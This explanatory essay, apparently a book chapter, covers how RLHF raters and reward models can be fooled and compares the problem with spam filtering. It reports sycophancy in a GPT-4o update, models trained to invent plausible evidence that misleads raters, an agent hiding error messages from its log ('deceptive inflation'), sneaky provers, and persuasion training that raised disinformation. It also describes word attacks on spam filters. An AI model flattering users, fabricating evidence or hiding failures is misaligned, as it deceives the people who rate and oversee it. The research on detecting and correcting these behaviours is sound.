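Training on preference data can also reduce the weight a reward model puts on style. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of an open-source reward model from before and after it was trained on some 160,000 human comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo labeled the texts for 19 features, and a regression estimated how many points each feature added to the reward. The estimate for harmlessness rose from −0.85 points to 2.09, while the estimate for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

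The earlier version's high reward for eloquence also came from preference data, mostly comparisons of web answers and summaries. What raters are asked to judge probably matters. Zhang and colleagues also found less formatting bias in a dataset in which GPT-4 scored truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness separately before giving an overall verdict.

After the new training, the reward model agreed with people on 74% of the comparisons, up from 57%. It still disagreed on the rest, even though it had been trained on them. Some of the labels may have been poor. GPT-4 Turbo sided with the human choice only 34% of the time where the reward model was wrong both before and after training, compared with 86% where the reward model was right both times. GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model could also have made the same mistakes. But rewriting texts in a more positive tone made the reward model more likely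 to disagree with people, and poor labels are a less likely explanation for that.

### Adjusting a leaderboard for style

Chatbot Arena turns its visitors' votes into a ranking of models with the Bradley-Terry formula, the same one that developers use to train reward models. In 2024, the research group that ran the site wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the group added style to the formula:

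log odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + sum of (style weight × style difference)

The style differences are in length and in the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Each difference is measured relative to the total for the two answers, since 20 extra tokens matter more in a short answer than in a long one, and then put on a common scale. The regression estimates the models' strengths and the style weights together from all the votes. Length had the largest weight, 0.249, while the other three were between 0.019 and 0.031.

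Suppose model A beats model B in 55% of votes, and A's answers are longer by one unit on that scale. A 55% win rate is a log odds of 0.20, and the extra length contributes 0.25. If the answers were equally long, A's log odds would be -0.05, so A would win about 49% of votes and rank below B. The regression has to estimate the 0.25 weight from the site's other votes, because it can't separate strength from length if one model's answers are always longer by the same amount.

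LMSYS found that the adjustment moved some models a long way:

| Model | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |

Arena, as the site is now called, later added emoji and tone to the regression. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the model to insult them.

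These results are observational, so the adjustment can correct too much. If an answer is longer because it explains its reasoning, the regression may count part of the explanation's benefit as style. The adjustment can also correct too little, because any bias missing from the formula still counts as strength. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site went back to the unadjusted formula for its search leaderboard in August 2025, after finding that style had different effects there. In May 2026, it corrected one group of votes for two newly discovered biases, one toward the answer on the left and the other toward models from the same company as the earlier replies in the conversation.

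The adjustment corrects the ranking but not the votes, so a reward model trained on the raw votes can still learn their biases.

### Picking the version that voters like best

Developers can also optimize for votes without training on them, by testing several versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let some companies do this privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The researchers disclosed that several of them worked at Cohere, whose models also competed on the site.

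Part of the advantage is luck. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names, and the two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that was a 95% interval, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points above their true score on average. Two versions that differed scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

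New votes can remove the luck from a privately tested model's score, and since September 2025 Arena has marked such scores as preliminary until it collects enough votes after the public release. But new votes won't help if the chosen version suits voters' taste in style. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that Arena described as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). That version was one of the models that dropped when Arena adjusted for tone and emoji.

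Singh and colleagues tested how much a developer could gain by training on data from Chatbot Arena. They trained three copies of a model, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples taken from the site. On a set of difficult questions from the site, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with a Llama model. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting, meaning the model learned to do well on the site without improving in general.

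The evidence for overfitting is only moderate. Practice at answering users' questions wouldn't necessarily raise a model's score on a knowledge exam, so the flat MMLU results don't show that the gain in the comparisons was spurious. GPT-4o judged those comparisons and may favor the same formatting as GPT-4 Turbo, so the experiment can't show whether the answers were better or only looked better.

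### The flattering GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User ratings can favor agreeable answers, so they probably made the problem worse. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't publish a test that isolated the effect of the ratings. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations may have added to the flattery in some cases.

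Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But the test relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, much the same kind of approval that the new reward was based on. It therefore wasn't an independent check, just as users' site blocks stopped being one once Google used them in its ranking. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well.

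OpenAI could see that something was wrong by the second day after the full release. The company said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. If flattery is pleasant in one answer but tiresome after twenty, a rating of one answer will miss the problem, though users may notice it within days.

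This case supports the pessimists on what happens when developers reward approval, but also the optimists, because people noticed the fault and OpenAI reversed it within a week. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release because of its testers' concerns, even when user tests look good.

### Training models to win over an audience

The GPT-4o update became sycophantic by accident, but other researchers have deliberately trained models to win over an audience and measured what else changed. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o-mini simulated the audience by playing 20 different people, who each chose between two messages and explained why. El and Zou then trained each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred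 and, in one version, on the audience's explanations too.

Training raised the models' win rates against their untrained versions by up to 7.5 percentage points. GPT-4o then checked the messages for harmful content. In the version that used explanations, the rates changed as follows:

| Task | Model | Harm | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
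| Elections | Qwen | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Qwen | Populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% |
| Social media | Qwen | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. The headline figure of 188.6% more disinformation is for Qwen's social media posts, where the rate started below 2%.

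Most of the models' success must have come from something other than deception. The Llama model won 55.9% of sales comparisons after training, 5.9 points above an even split, while misrepresentation rose by only about 0.3 points. Even if every additional misleading pitch had gone from an even chance to a certain win, that would explain less than 0.2 points of the gain. Like the simulated audience, real people preferred the trained model's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The question was which description would make them more likely to buy, so their answers don't show whether they noticed the false claims.

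There is much more human evidence on political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 people. They tested 19 language models on 707 political issues and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting up to 27%. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also systematically reduced factual accuracy.

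The methods worked by getting models to use more information, which readers may take as a sign of quality. A reply full of specific facts and figures looks well researched, but a reader can't check them all during a conversation. This is more worrying than a preference for bold text, because a developer can't strip facts from an answer the way they can strip formatting. But some of these models had been trained specifically to persuade, whereas RLHF raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including four world-champion debaters, and found that AI could beat expert humans at changing people's attitudes.

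### When a preference for style does little harm

Zhang and colleagues treat a 50% win rate as unbiased in their matched pairs. But if two answers have the same words and one sets out the steps of a repair as a list, a reader has good reason to choose the list, which is just as accurate and may be easier to follow. A preference for formatting does harm when it leads a judge to choose worse content. Zhang and colleagues saw bold text lead GPT-4 to do this in some cases, but they don't report how often.

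In the Chatbot Arena regression, one unit of extra length raises a model's estimated win rate against an equally strong model from 50% to about 56%. An effect of this size can reorder models that are close together, as it did with Grok-2-mini, but it won't put a poor model ahead of a much better one. Most of the gap between strong and weak models in these votes therefore comes from something other than length and formatting, though the regression can't show that all of it is quality.

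Training can turn a harmless preference into a problem. A rater who likes lists for repair steps may not want one in a condolence letter, but a reward model that rewards any list will push the policy toward using lists everywhere. The risk may be greater when developers replace human raters with a language model. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 generally favored formatting more strongly than people did, and *Style Outweighs Substance* found that the preferences of language model judges didn't correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

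## Whether raters can tell a convincing answer from a correct one

A rater's fondness for lists does little damage if the rater still rejects wrong answers. Retraining a reward model also depends on raters being able to reject wrong answers. Wen and colleagues ran the most direct test of this ability so far. They trained two small language models with RLHF, then paid people to judge the output.

### Raters before and after RLHF

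The first model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had already decided which answer was right. The second model wrote Python programs for difficult problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with its problem, an average of 34 tests per problem. Both models had about seven billion parameters, small by current standards.

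Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the reading model, one with a reward model based on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other with the reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. They had no large collection of verdicts on programs, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose this reward to imitate the raters, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. Its correlation with a rater's verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between two raters.

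The reading evaluators were 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They had three minutes per question and could see the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run the code on their own tests. A verdict on a reading question paid $3 if correct and $1.50 if wrong. A verdict on a program paid between $1 and $9, with more for correct verdicts and the exact amount depending on the rater's confidence.

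| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | False approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares incorrect answers with other incorrect answers.

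In the first row, raters did worse than chance after the model was trained. If about half of the answers were correct, the 6-point rise in approval and 15.6-point rise in errors imply that raters also became about 10 points less likely to approve a correct one. Training had made wrong arguments more convincing and the arguments as a whole a poorer guide to the truth.

The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators in the first setup, 76% in the second and 90% in the third, so a few gullible raters can't explain the result. Evaluators also kept trying, spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests.

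The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but before training that evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, the model invented plausible statistics, chose real quotations that seemed to support the wrong answer, and stopped making the mid-argument contradictions that raters had used to catch it.

The programming model learned to avoid the mistakes that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Its incorrect programs also had more tangled logic and fewer helper functions, so raters gave up following the code and relied on their own tests. In one case, a rater approved the trained model's program after it passed all the tests the rater had written, even though it passed only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program failed the first test its rater wrote but passed 58.3% of the full set.

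Wen and colleagues also trained the models with rewards only for right answers and for programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, and false approvals rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. The harm therefore came mostly from the imperfect rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### Problems with the reading experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found that the reward models scored arguments about a story without receiving the story. The policy received only the story's opening, about 480 tokens. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether these openings contained enough information to answer the question, it said no in 86% to 88% of cases.

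The policy therefore had little chance of learning to be right, so it was close to inevitable that correctness wouldn't improve. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's terms, honest effort was hardly an available action. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training with Chatbot Arena votes, the policy chose the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time and justified whichever answer that letter marked.

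They then gave both models the full story, replaced the policy with a newer one that could read it, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the reward.

In another run, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and the new prompts but removed the story again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as they expected, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. This suggests that the missing story explains why the policy couldn't improve, but that the choice of model or prompt also affected whether it got worse. The run therefore doesn't support their claim that the original reward hacking was due entirely to the missing story.

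They didn't repeat the human study and reran only one of the three setups. The programming experiment had milder faults. Its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs.

In a reply printed with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, Wen and colleagues defend the setup as a deliberate model of flawed supervision. They argue that real raters don't have time to check a long article for every answer. That is a fair description of much rating work, but the original paper presented its training as standard practice and didn't mention that the reward models had no access to the story. A rater with the story and three minutes can also at least look up a quotation, which those reward models couldn't do.

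The measurements of the raters still hold despite these problems. The people in the study had the passage and had money at stake, yet they approved around two-thirds of the trained model's wrong answers. So a policy trained to sound plausible to a judge that can't check its answers can also fool people who can check a little. But the study no longer supports the claim that ordinary RLHF will push a policy in that direction when being right would earn a higher score.

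Less direct evidence also supports the original result. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF on a set of tasks called Marketplace. After RLHF, more than 80% of its answers received the top rating, a 48% increase. Empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true) also became more common. Nobody has yet published a replication of Wen and colleagues' human study that fixes its faults and uses a current model. Such a model would be right more often, but its mistakes might be harder to find.

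### Raters who see only part of the work

Raters often can't see everything they are judging, and a judge without the story is an extreme case. Software agents, for example, do much of their work out of sight, and a rater may have only a summary or a log to go on. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically what RLHF rewards in that situation.

In their main example, an AI agent installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips. The rater sees only the log, and the agent can add a short instruction to its command that keeps error messages out of it. Suppose installing the driver earns 1 point and installing CUDA earns another 10. A failed CUDA installation loses 5 points, and hiding the failure loses 1 more. Suppose also that a rater who finds no mention of CUDA thinks it equally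 likely that the agent hid a failure or never tried.

| What happened | True value | What the log contains | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both installations worked | 11 | Two success messages | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error visible | −4 | One success, one error | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 | One success message | −2 |
| Agent stopped after the driver | 1 | One success message | −2 |

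The −2 is the average of −5 and 1. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, an agent that leaves errors visible averages 3.5 points, and the rater estimates this correctly. An agent that hides errors averages only 3 points, but the rater estimates 4.5. RLHF optimizes for the rater's estimates, so it trains the agent to hide errors.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. A policy shows it if the rater overestimates its results by more than those of the best possible policy and also rates it higher than that policy. Here the average overestimate is 1.5 points, compared with zero for the agent that leaves errors visible. The definition doesn't require the agent to know anything about the rater. Scott Emmons, a co-author of the paper, said in an interview (Filan's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*) that trial and error is enough. He compared the agent to a child who is told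 to clean the house and sweeps the dirt under the furniture.

More suspicion would help in this example, but leaving errors visible becomes the agent's better strategy only when the rater thinks a hidden failure is more than 83% likely. Suspicion can also lead the agent to do worse work. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so that the agent should stop after installing the driver. A rater who is 90% sure that any short log conceals a failure values that choice at −4.4. The agent gets a better rating if it attempts the CUDA installation anyway and leaves any errors visible, which the rater values at −2.5. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, in which the policy does worse work in order to correct the rater's low opinion of it. Emmons compares it to a child who carries the broom through the living room so that the parents will notice.

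Their theorem covers cases where the same events always produce the same log. If the policy that RLHF favors isn't truly the best one, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens or how much harm it does. It also assumes the rater doesn't know how the policy behaves. Anyone who discovered that this agent always hides its errors would read a short log as a failure, so hiding them would no longer work. Occasional full inspections could therefore help more than their number suggests.

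Another remedy is to tell the training algorithm what the rater can and can't see. In small simulations, this produced the best policy in three of four cases. It failed in the case above because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so no number of comparisons between logs can distinguish an agent that hides errors from one that doesn't.

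The simplest remedy is to give the judge more reference material. *ContextRL* (2026) collected 30,000 false approvals and asked reward models to judge them again with varying amounts of it. Reward models found more of the errors when they had more material. Giving Chandna and colleagues' reward model the story applies the same remedy.

### Experienced reviewers and written critiques

OpenAI's experience with code review suggests that using more experienced raters and giving them more time isn't enough. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, worked with contractors who also supplied training data for ChatGPT and who reported a median of five years' experience with Python. The contractors took about 50 minutes over each answer, five times what Wen and colleagues allowed, and could run the code and consult manuals. They still found fewer of the bugs planted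 in the code than ChatGPT did.

McAleese and colleagues give three reasons why contractors missed bugs: they wrote short reviews, some didn't know the particular software library, and some bugs were hard. A longer time limit might fix only the first. But neither this study nor the one by Wen and colleagues compared the same people with more and less time, so neither shows how much an extra ten minutes would improve accuracy.

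OpenAI responded by training CriticGPT to point out errors in code. But a critic trained on raters' approval could learn to write persuasive critiques instead of correct ones. To avoid this, McAleese and colleagues had contractors plant bugs in working answers and describe them. Raters comparing critiques then knew of at least one real bug that a good critique should mention. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

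Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on naturally occurring errors. People who started from its comments wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, though no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. They removed some of the nonexistent bugs it had reported, but their reviews still contained more false alarms than those written by people alone.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reread the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of those cases, the second person found a fault serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person rerated "flawless" answers without a critique, this happened 6% of the time.

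The gap between 24% and 6% overstates how much a critique improves a rater's judgment. The critic had already picked out the suspicious answers, so the 24% comes from a worse batch. Some second raters may also have believed the critic about a fault that wasn't there. Finding the suspicious answers is still useful, because developers can direct experts to them. McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether a policy trained on the corrected ratings would write better code, and they warn that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own.

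### Training models to write answers that people can check

Another approach changes the answers instead of the raters. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024), a large "prover" model solved grade-school math problems, and a smaller "verifier" model judged whether each solution was right.

In each round of training, the researchers first trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using the prover's output from earlier rounds. They then trained the prover in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned the most reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepted. In the "sneaky" role, it earned the most for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted. The researchers added the sneaky solutions to the verifier's training data for the next round. This is much like retraining a spam filter on the latest spam, except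 that the developers also train the model that produces the deceptive examples.

People with limited time then checked the solutions. Only the small verifier had taken part in training, but as the helpful solutions were written for this weaker checker, people also became more accurate at judging them as training went on. They became less accurate at judging the sneaky solutions, because practice at fooling the verifier made those errors harder for people to catch too.

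A prover trained only to get the right answer solved more problems than the helpful prover, but people found its solutions hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy lost in training for clarity a "legibility tax". Similarly, when Wen and colleagues trained the reading model on correctness alone, its answers improved, but its explanations were so unconvincing that raters often said they were unsure.

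The method needs problems with known answers, because training the prover and the verifier requires knowing which solutions are correct. Developers could use it to teach clear writing on math and hope that the clarity carries over to harder questions. Kirchner and colleagues left training without known answers for later work.

### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. Proponents hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose when a capable opponent is looking for the flaw.

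*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent large test with people. It reports five experiments with 507 participants on unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects, such as the safety of mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between two statements, read or took part in an exchange with Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers balanced each group so that about half its members started with a false belief about the subject.

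| What participants had | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate between two AI systems | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One AI adviser, assigned a side | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a vote among several people | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The single adviser stands in for ordinary RLHF, where a rater reads one model's case for its own answer. It didn't help at all. Debate did, but the 16-point gain somewhat overstates the benefit because the debate group started 10 points lower. That group finished 9 points ahead, with judges right 57.6% of the time, which is only modestly better than a coin flip. Confidence was informative, though. After a debate, judgments made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but they made up little more than a quarter of the judgments.

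Language models gained less from judging debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, most other models showed no significant change, and the small model Gemma fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. This matters because developers who can't afford people for every judgment would like to use a weaker model as the judge.

In earlier studies, according to Carro and colleagues, debate tended to help when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge and quote it against each other. Without that advantage, debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge directly. Carro and colleagues also describe two attempts in 2026 to train models through debate. Wells and colleagues raised accuracy on math problems, but their debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found less reward hacking than under standard training with AI feedback, the first evidence of that kind.

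### Why labels are more reliable in email

Email users also mislabel mail, as Lowd and Meek's volunteers did. But most of these mistakes are unrelated to how cleverly the sender wrote the message, so they tend to cancel out when many people label similar mail.

If each of five people mislabels a message 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. On the reading task, Wen and colleagues' raters each approved a wrong answer 41.0% of the time before the policy was trained, and a majority of five would have done so about 33% of the time. After training with the first reward model, the individual rate was 65.1%, and the majority's would be about 77%. Adding raters reduces the error when each is right more than half the time, but increases it once training the policy has made each wrong more than half the time. Real raters aren't independent, and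 some answers fool nearly everyone, so the true figures would differ. Voting helped in Carro and colleagues' study because debate had already raised individual judges' accuracy above 50%.

Raters also disagree about values, where there may be no correct label to recover. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the least consistent raters from RLHF data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that people often make up an opinion on the spot when asked for one. This is less of a problem in spam filtering, where users decide whether they wanted a newsletter.

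Spotting fraud is the email task most like rating an AI model's answers, because a recipient who believes a fake invoice will label it as legitimate. But the fraud victim usually finds out after losing the money and can then report the message, while an RLHF rater who approves a false explanation will probably never learn that it was false.

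## How fast spam filters lost accuracy and what retraining restored

If retraining can keep a judge accurate anywhere, it should work in email, where the labels are fairly reliable. Researchers have tested how well old filters handle newer spam and how quickly someone can deliberately beat a filter.

### Six filters and twelve years of spam

For *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran six releases of SpamAssassin, dating from October 2002 to June 2009, on 2,223,353 spam messages. The messages came from the Spam Archive, which Bruce Guenter has collected since 1998 using spam traps, addresses that exist only to attract spam. The researchers used only the rules that examine the message itself and switched off those that consult blocklists, because they couldn't get old copies of all the lists.

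SpamAssassin's developers had rewritten much of the rule set for each release. The January 2007 release added 367 rules and dropped 231. For every message, Calais Guerra and colleagues recorded which release had the most rules that matched it. The January 2007 release was the best match for more than 65% of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Every release except the oldest did best on spam from the year before it came out. The researchers conclude that spammers begin to drop tactics as soon as a new release detects them.

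The filter that best matches a message isn't necessarily the only one that blocks it. If a message breaks four rules in one release and five in another, both releases may block it. Calais Guerra and colleagues also sorted the messages into four groups by which releases gave them the 5 points needed to count as spam, and these results are more informative about accuracy.

| Kind of spam | Share of archive | Caught by 2002 release | 2005 release | 2007 release | 2009 release |
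|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar spam, such as undisguised drug advertisements | 41% | 57% | 88% | 98% | 97% |
| Spam that became common around 2004 | 36% | 7% | 22% | 100% | 99% |
| Spam that grew from 2007 | 12% | 18% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Spam mostly from before 2002 | 11% | 17% | 2% | 33% | 0% |

With the groups weighted by size, the 2002 release caught about 30% of the archive and the 2009 release about 87%. A working installation would do better because it would also use blocklists.

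The table also shows that developers who wrote rules by hand needed two years or more to respond to a major change. The second kind of spam became the most common around 2004, but the first of these releases to catch it reliably came out in January 2007. The third kind started growing in 2007 and got past the rules until June 2009. The gap between the releases in the study also grew, from 9 months to 29 months.

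Old spam could also become a problem again. The 2009 release caught almost none of the oldest group, which had nearly died out before 2002 but was growing slightly by the end of the study. In 2010, the newest release was the best match for 60% of spam, and the 2007 release was the best match for more than 15%, a share that had started to rise. Calais Guerra and colleagues suspect that some spammers had noticed that the newer rules missed an older tactic, while others may have been using old mailing software. The researchers suggest running old and new filters together, since deleting a rule after spammers abandon a trick makes the trick useful again.

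Some tricks disappeared after SpamAssassin began detecting them. A pattern of zeros in the message's ID, for example, fell from 15% of spam to none after the July 2003 release added a rule for it. But illegal characters in the subject line rose from 1% of spam to 5% after detection began, and declined only after 2008. A trick that adds a point to a message's spam score can still be worth using if the total stays below SpamAssassin's threshold.

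Some of the features that spread may not have been tricks. Five of the ten examples that Calais Guerra and colleagues list concern the name the sending computer gives when it connects to a mail server. A spammer who sends mail through hijacked home computers may not have bothered to change that name.

### How much of the decline was a reaction to filters

Rules written from last year's spam would fit this year's less well even if no spammer reacted to a filter. Suppose that 55% of spam campaigns end within a year because the product sells out or the fraud stops working, and that the campaigns that replace them fit other filter releases better. A release that was the best match for 65% of the first year's spam would then be the best match for only 29% of the next year's. Calais Guerra and colleagues found a drop of about that size.

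Spam topics come and go. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering* (2003), describes a flood of advertisements in April 2003 for "Iraq's Most Wanted" playing cards. The campaign soon ended, and most of the words specific to it stopped being useful to filters. "Nigeria" became a strong sign of spam when a money-transfer fraud spread, and spam of that type declined quickly after the people responsible were arrested. Fawcett treats these changes separately from deliberate evasion, such as disguised spellings.

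A change in the Spam Archive may also have contributed to the drop. *Is Email Business Dying?* (Wang, Irani and Pu, 2014) used the same archive and reports that one of its traps received a rapidly growing amount of mail during 2006, most of it duplicates of other spam. Guenter disabled that trap after 2006. Calais Guerra and colleagues credit the new release for the quick disappearance of unusual features found in the spam of 2006, but some of those features may have disappeared because the trap was disabled.

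The timing of a decline can help distinguish a reaction to filters from ordinary change. In a 2006 study of the same archive, Pu and Webb found that spammers' use of HTML code to disguise words peaked in 2003 and fell slowly from the end of that year. They thought filters had caused the decline. Calais Guerra and colleagues found that SpamAssassin first included rules for this trick in its June 2004 release, and they took this as support for that explanation. But the decline had started about six months earlier, so SpamAssassin's new rules can't have started it, although other filters may have detected the trick before then.

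Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009), in *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, measured how much accuracy a filter loses when no one is trying to beat it specifically. They trained a filter on one month of a person's mail, tested it on the most recent month, and repeated the test with progressively older training mail. They measured error as the chance that the filter scores a randomly chosen legitimate message as more spam-like than a randomly chosen spam message.

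In one mailbox, the error rose from about 0.015% to 0.025% as the training mail aged by ten months, a change well within the margin of error. In the other, it rose from 0.02% to between 0.1% and 0.2% after six or seven months. Even at 0.2%, the filter ranked only one pair in 500 the wrong way around. Spammers were reacting to filters in general during those months, so the figures include some deliberate evasion as well as ordinary change. Together, these did much less damage than one might expect from the SpamAssassin results, though the study covered only two mailboxes and one type of filter.

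The filter lost more accuracy when it could use only the body of each message, with the error rising from 0.6% to 1.7% in one mailbox and from 0.02% to 0.1% in the other. Martins da Cruz and Cormack suggest that spammers change what they write more often than how they send it. Reward models usually have only the text to go on, so the smaller loss with headers included is a poor guide to how much accuracy they will lose over time.

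### Does spam change slowly or quickly?

Terry Sullivan argued in 2004 that the volatility of spam was a myth. Thomas Juntunen, who supplied the spam, summarized the result on a mailing list, writing that spam changes "a lot more slowly than common thought suggests" (Juntunen, 2004). Juntunen had kept every spam message received since late 2000 and ran about 12,000 of them through SpamAssassin, though Calais Guerra and colleagues put Sullivan's sample at 2,500. Sullivan statistically reduced the pattern of rule matches to two dimensions. The one that hardly changed over time accounted for 70% of the information in the data, and the one that did change accounted for 16%.

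Pu and Webb instead followed each SpamAssassin rule separately and found much more change. They called a trick extinct if its share of spam fell to zero or nearly zero, and coexistent if it remained in use despite the filters. Of the 495 rules, they classed 236 as extinct, 64 as coexistent and 195 as mixed or highly variable. Irwin and Friedman, in *Spam Construction Trends*, repeated the study on 169,274 messages from 2003 to 2007 and counted 316 extinct, 197 coexistent and 111 variable, so about half of the tricks died out in both studies.

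The second study's count of extinctions is probably too high. Pu and Webb hadn't published their exact method, so Irwin and Friedman wrote their own, in which a trick missing from the final month can't count as coexistent. Their data averaged only 3,385 messages a month. A trick that steadily appears in one of every 5,000 spam messages would be missing from an average month about half the time, and their method could then class it as extinct even though its use had never changed.

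Sullivan's result is compatible with these counts because Sullivan measured the overall pattern, which common features dominate, while Pu and Webb gave rare and common tricks equal weight. Sullivan's method also can't detect a new trick until somebody writes a rule for it, so it probably underestimates change. But a spammer may not need to change much. In Dalvi and colleagues' game, adding a few innocent words gets a message past the filter, and those words would barely affect a measure of overall change.

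### Searching for words that a filter trusts

Lowd and Meek tested how fast a determined attacker could beat a particular filter, which the studies of old spam can't show. They tried to find the innocent words that would get the most spam through their two Hotmail filters.

The first attacks used no feedback from the filter. Adding random dictionary words backfired because spammers were already doing it, so those words had become slightly more typical of spam than of legitimate mail. A better method was to compare public collections of ordinary English, such as news articles, with an archive of recent spam, and add the words that were much more common in the ordinary text. This is close to how a naive Bayes filter calculates its weights, so a spammer can approximate the filter without seeing it.

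The other attacks send test messages to the filter. The attacker starts with one message that the filter accepts and one that it blocks, then changes the first into the second one word at a time until the filter blocks it. The resulting message is only just over the threshold. The attacker then adds a dictionary word to this message and sends it again. If the filter now accepts the message, the word is a good one. A longer version also compares the good words with each other to find the strongest.

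The table gives the number of words needed to get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in parentheses.

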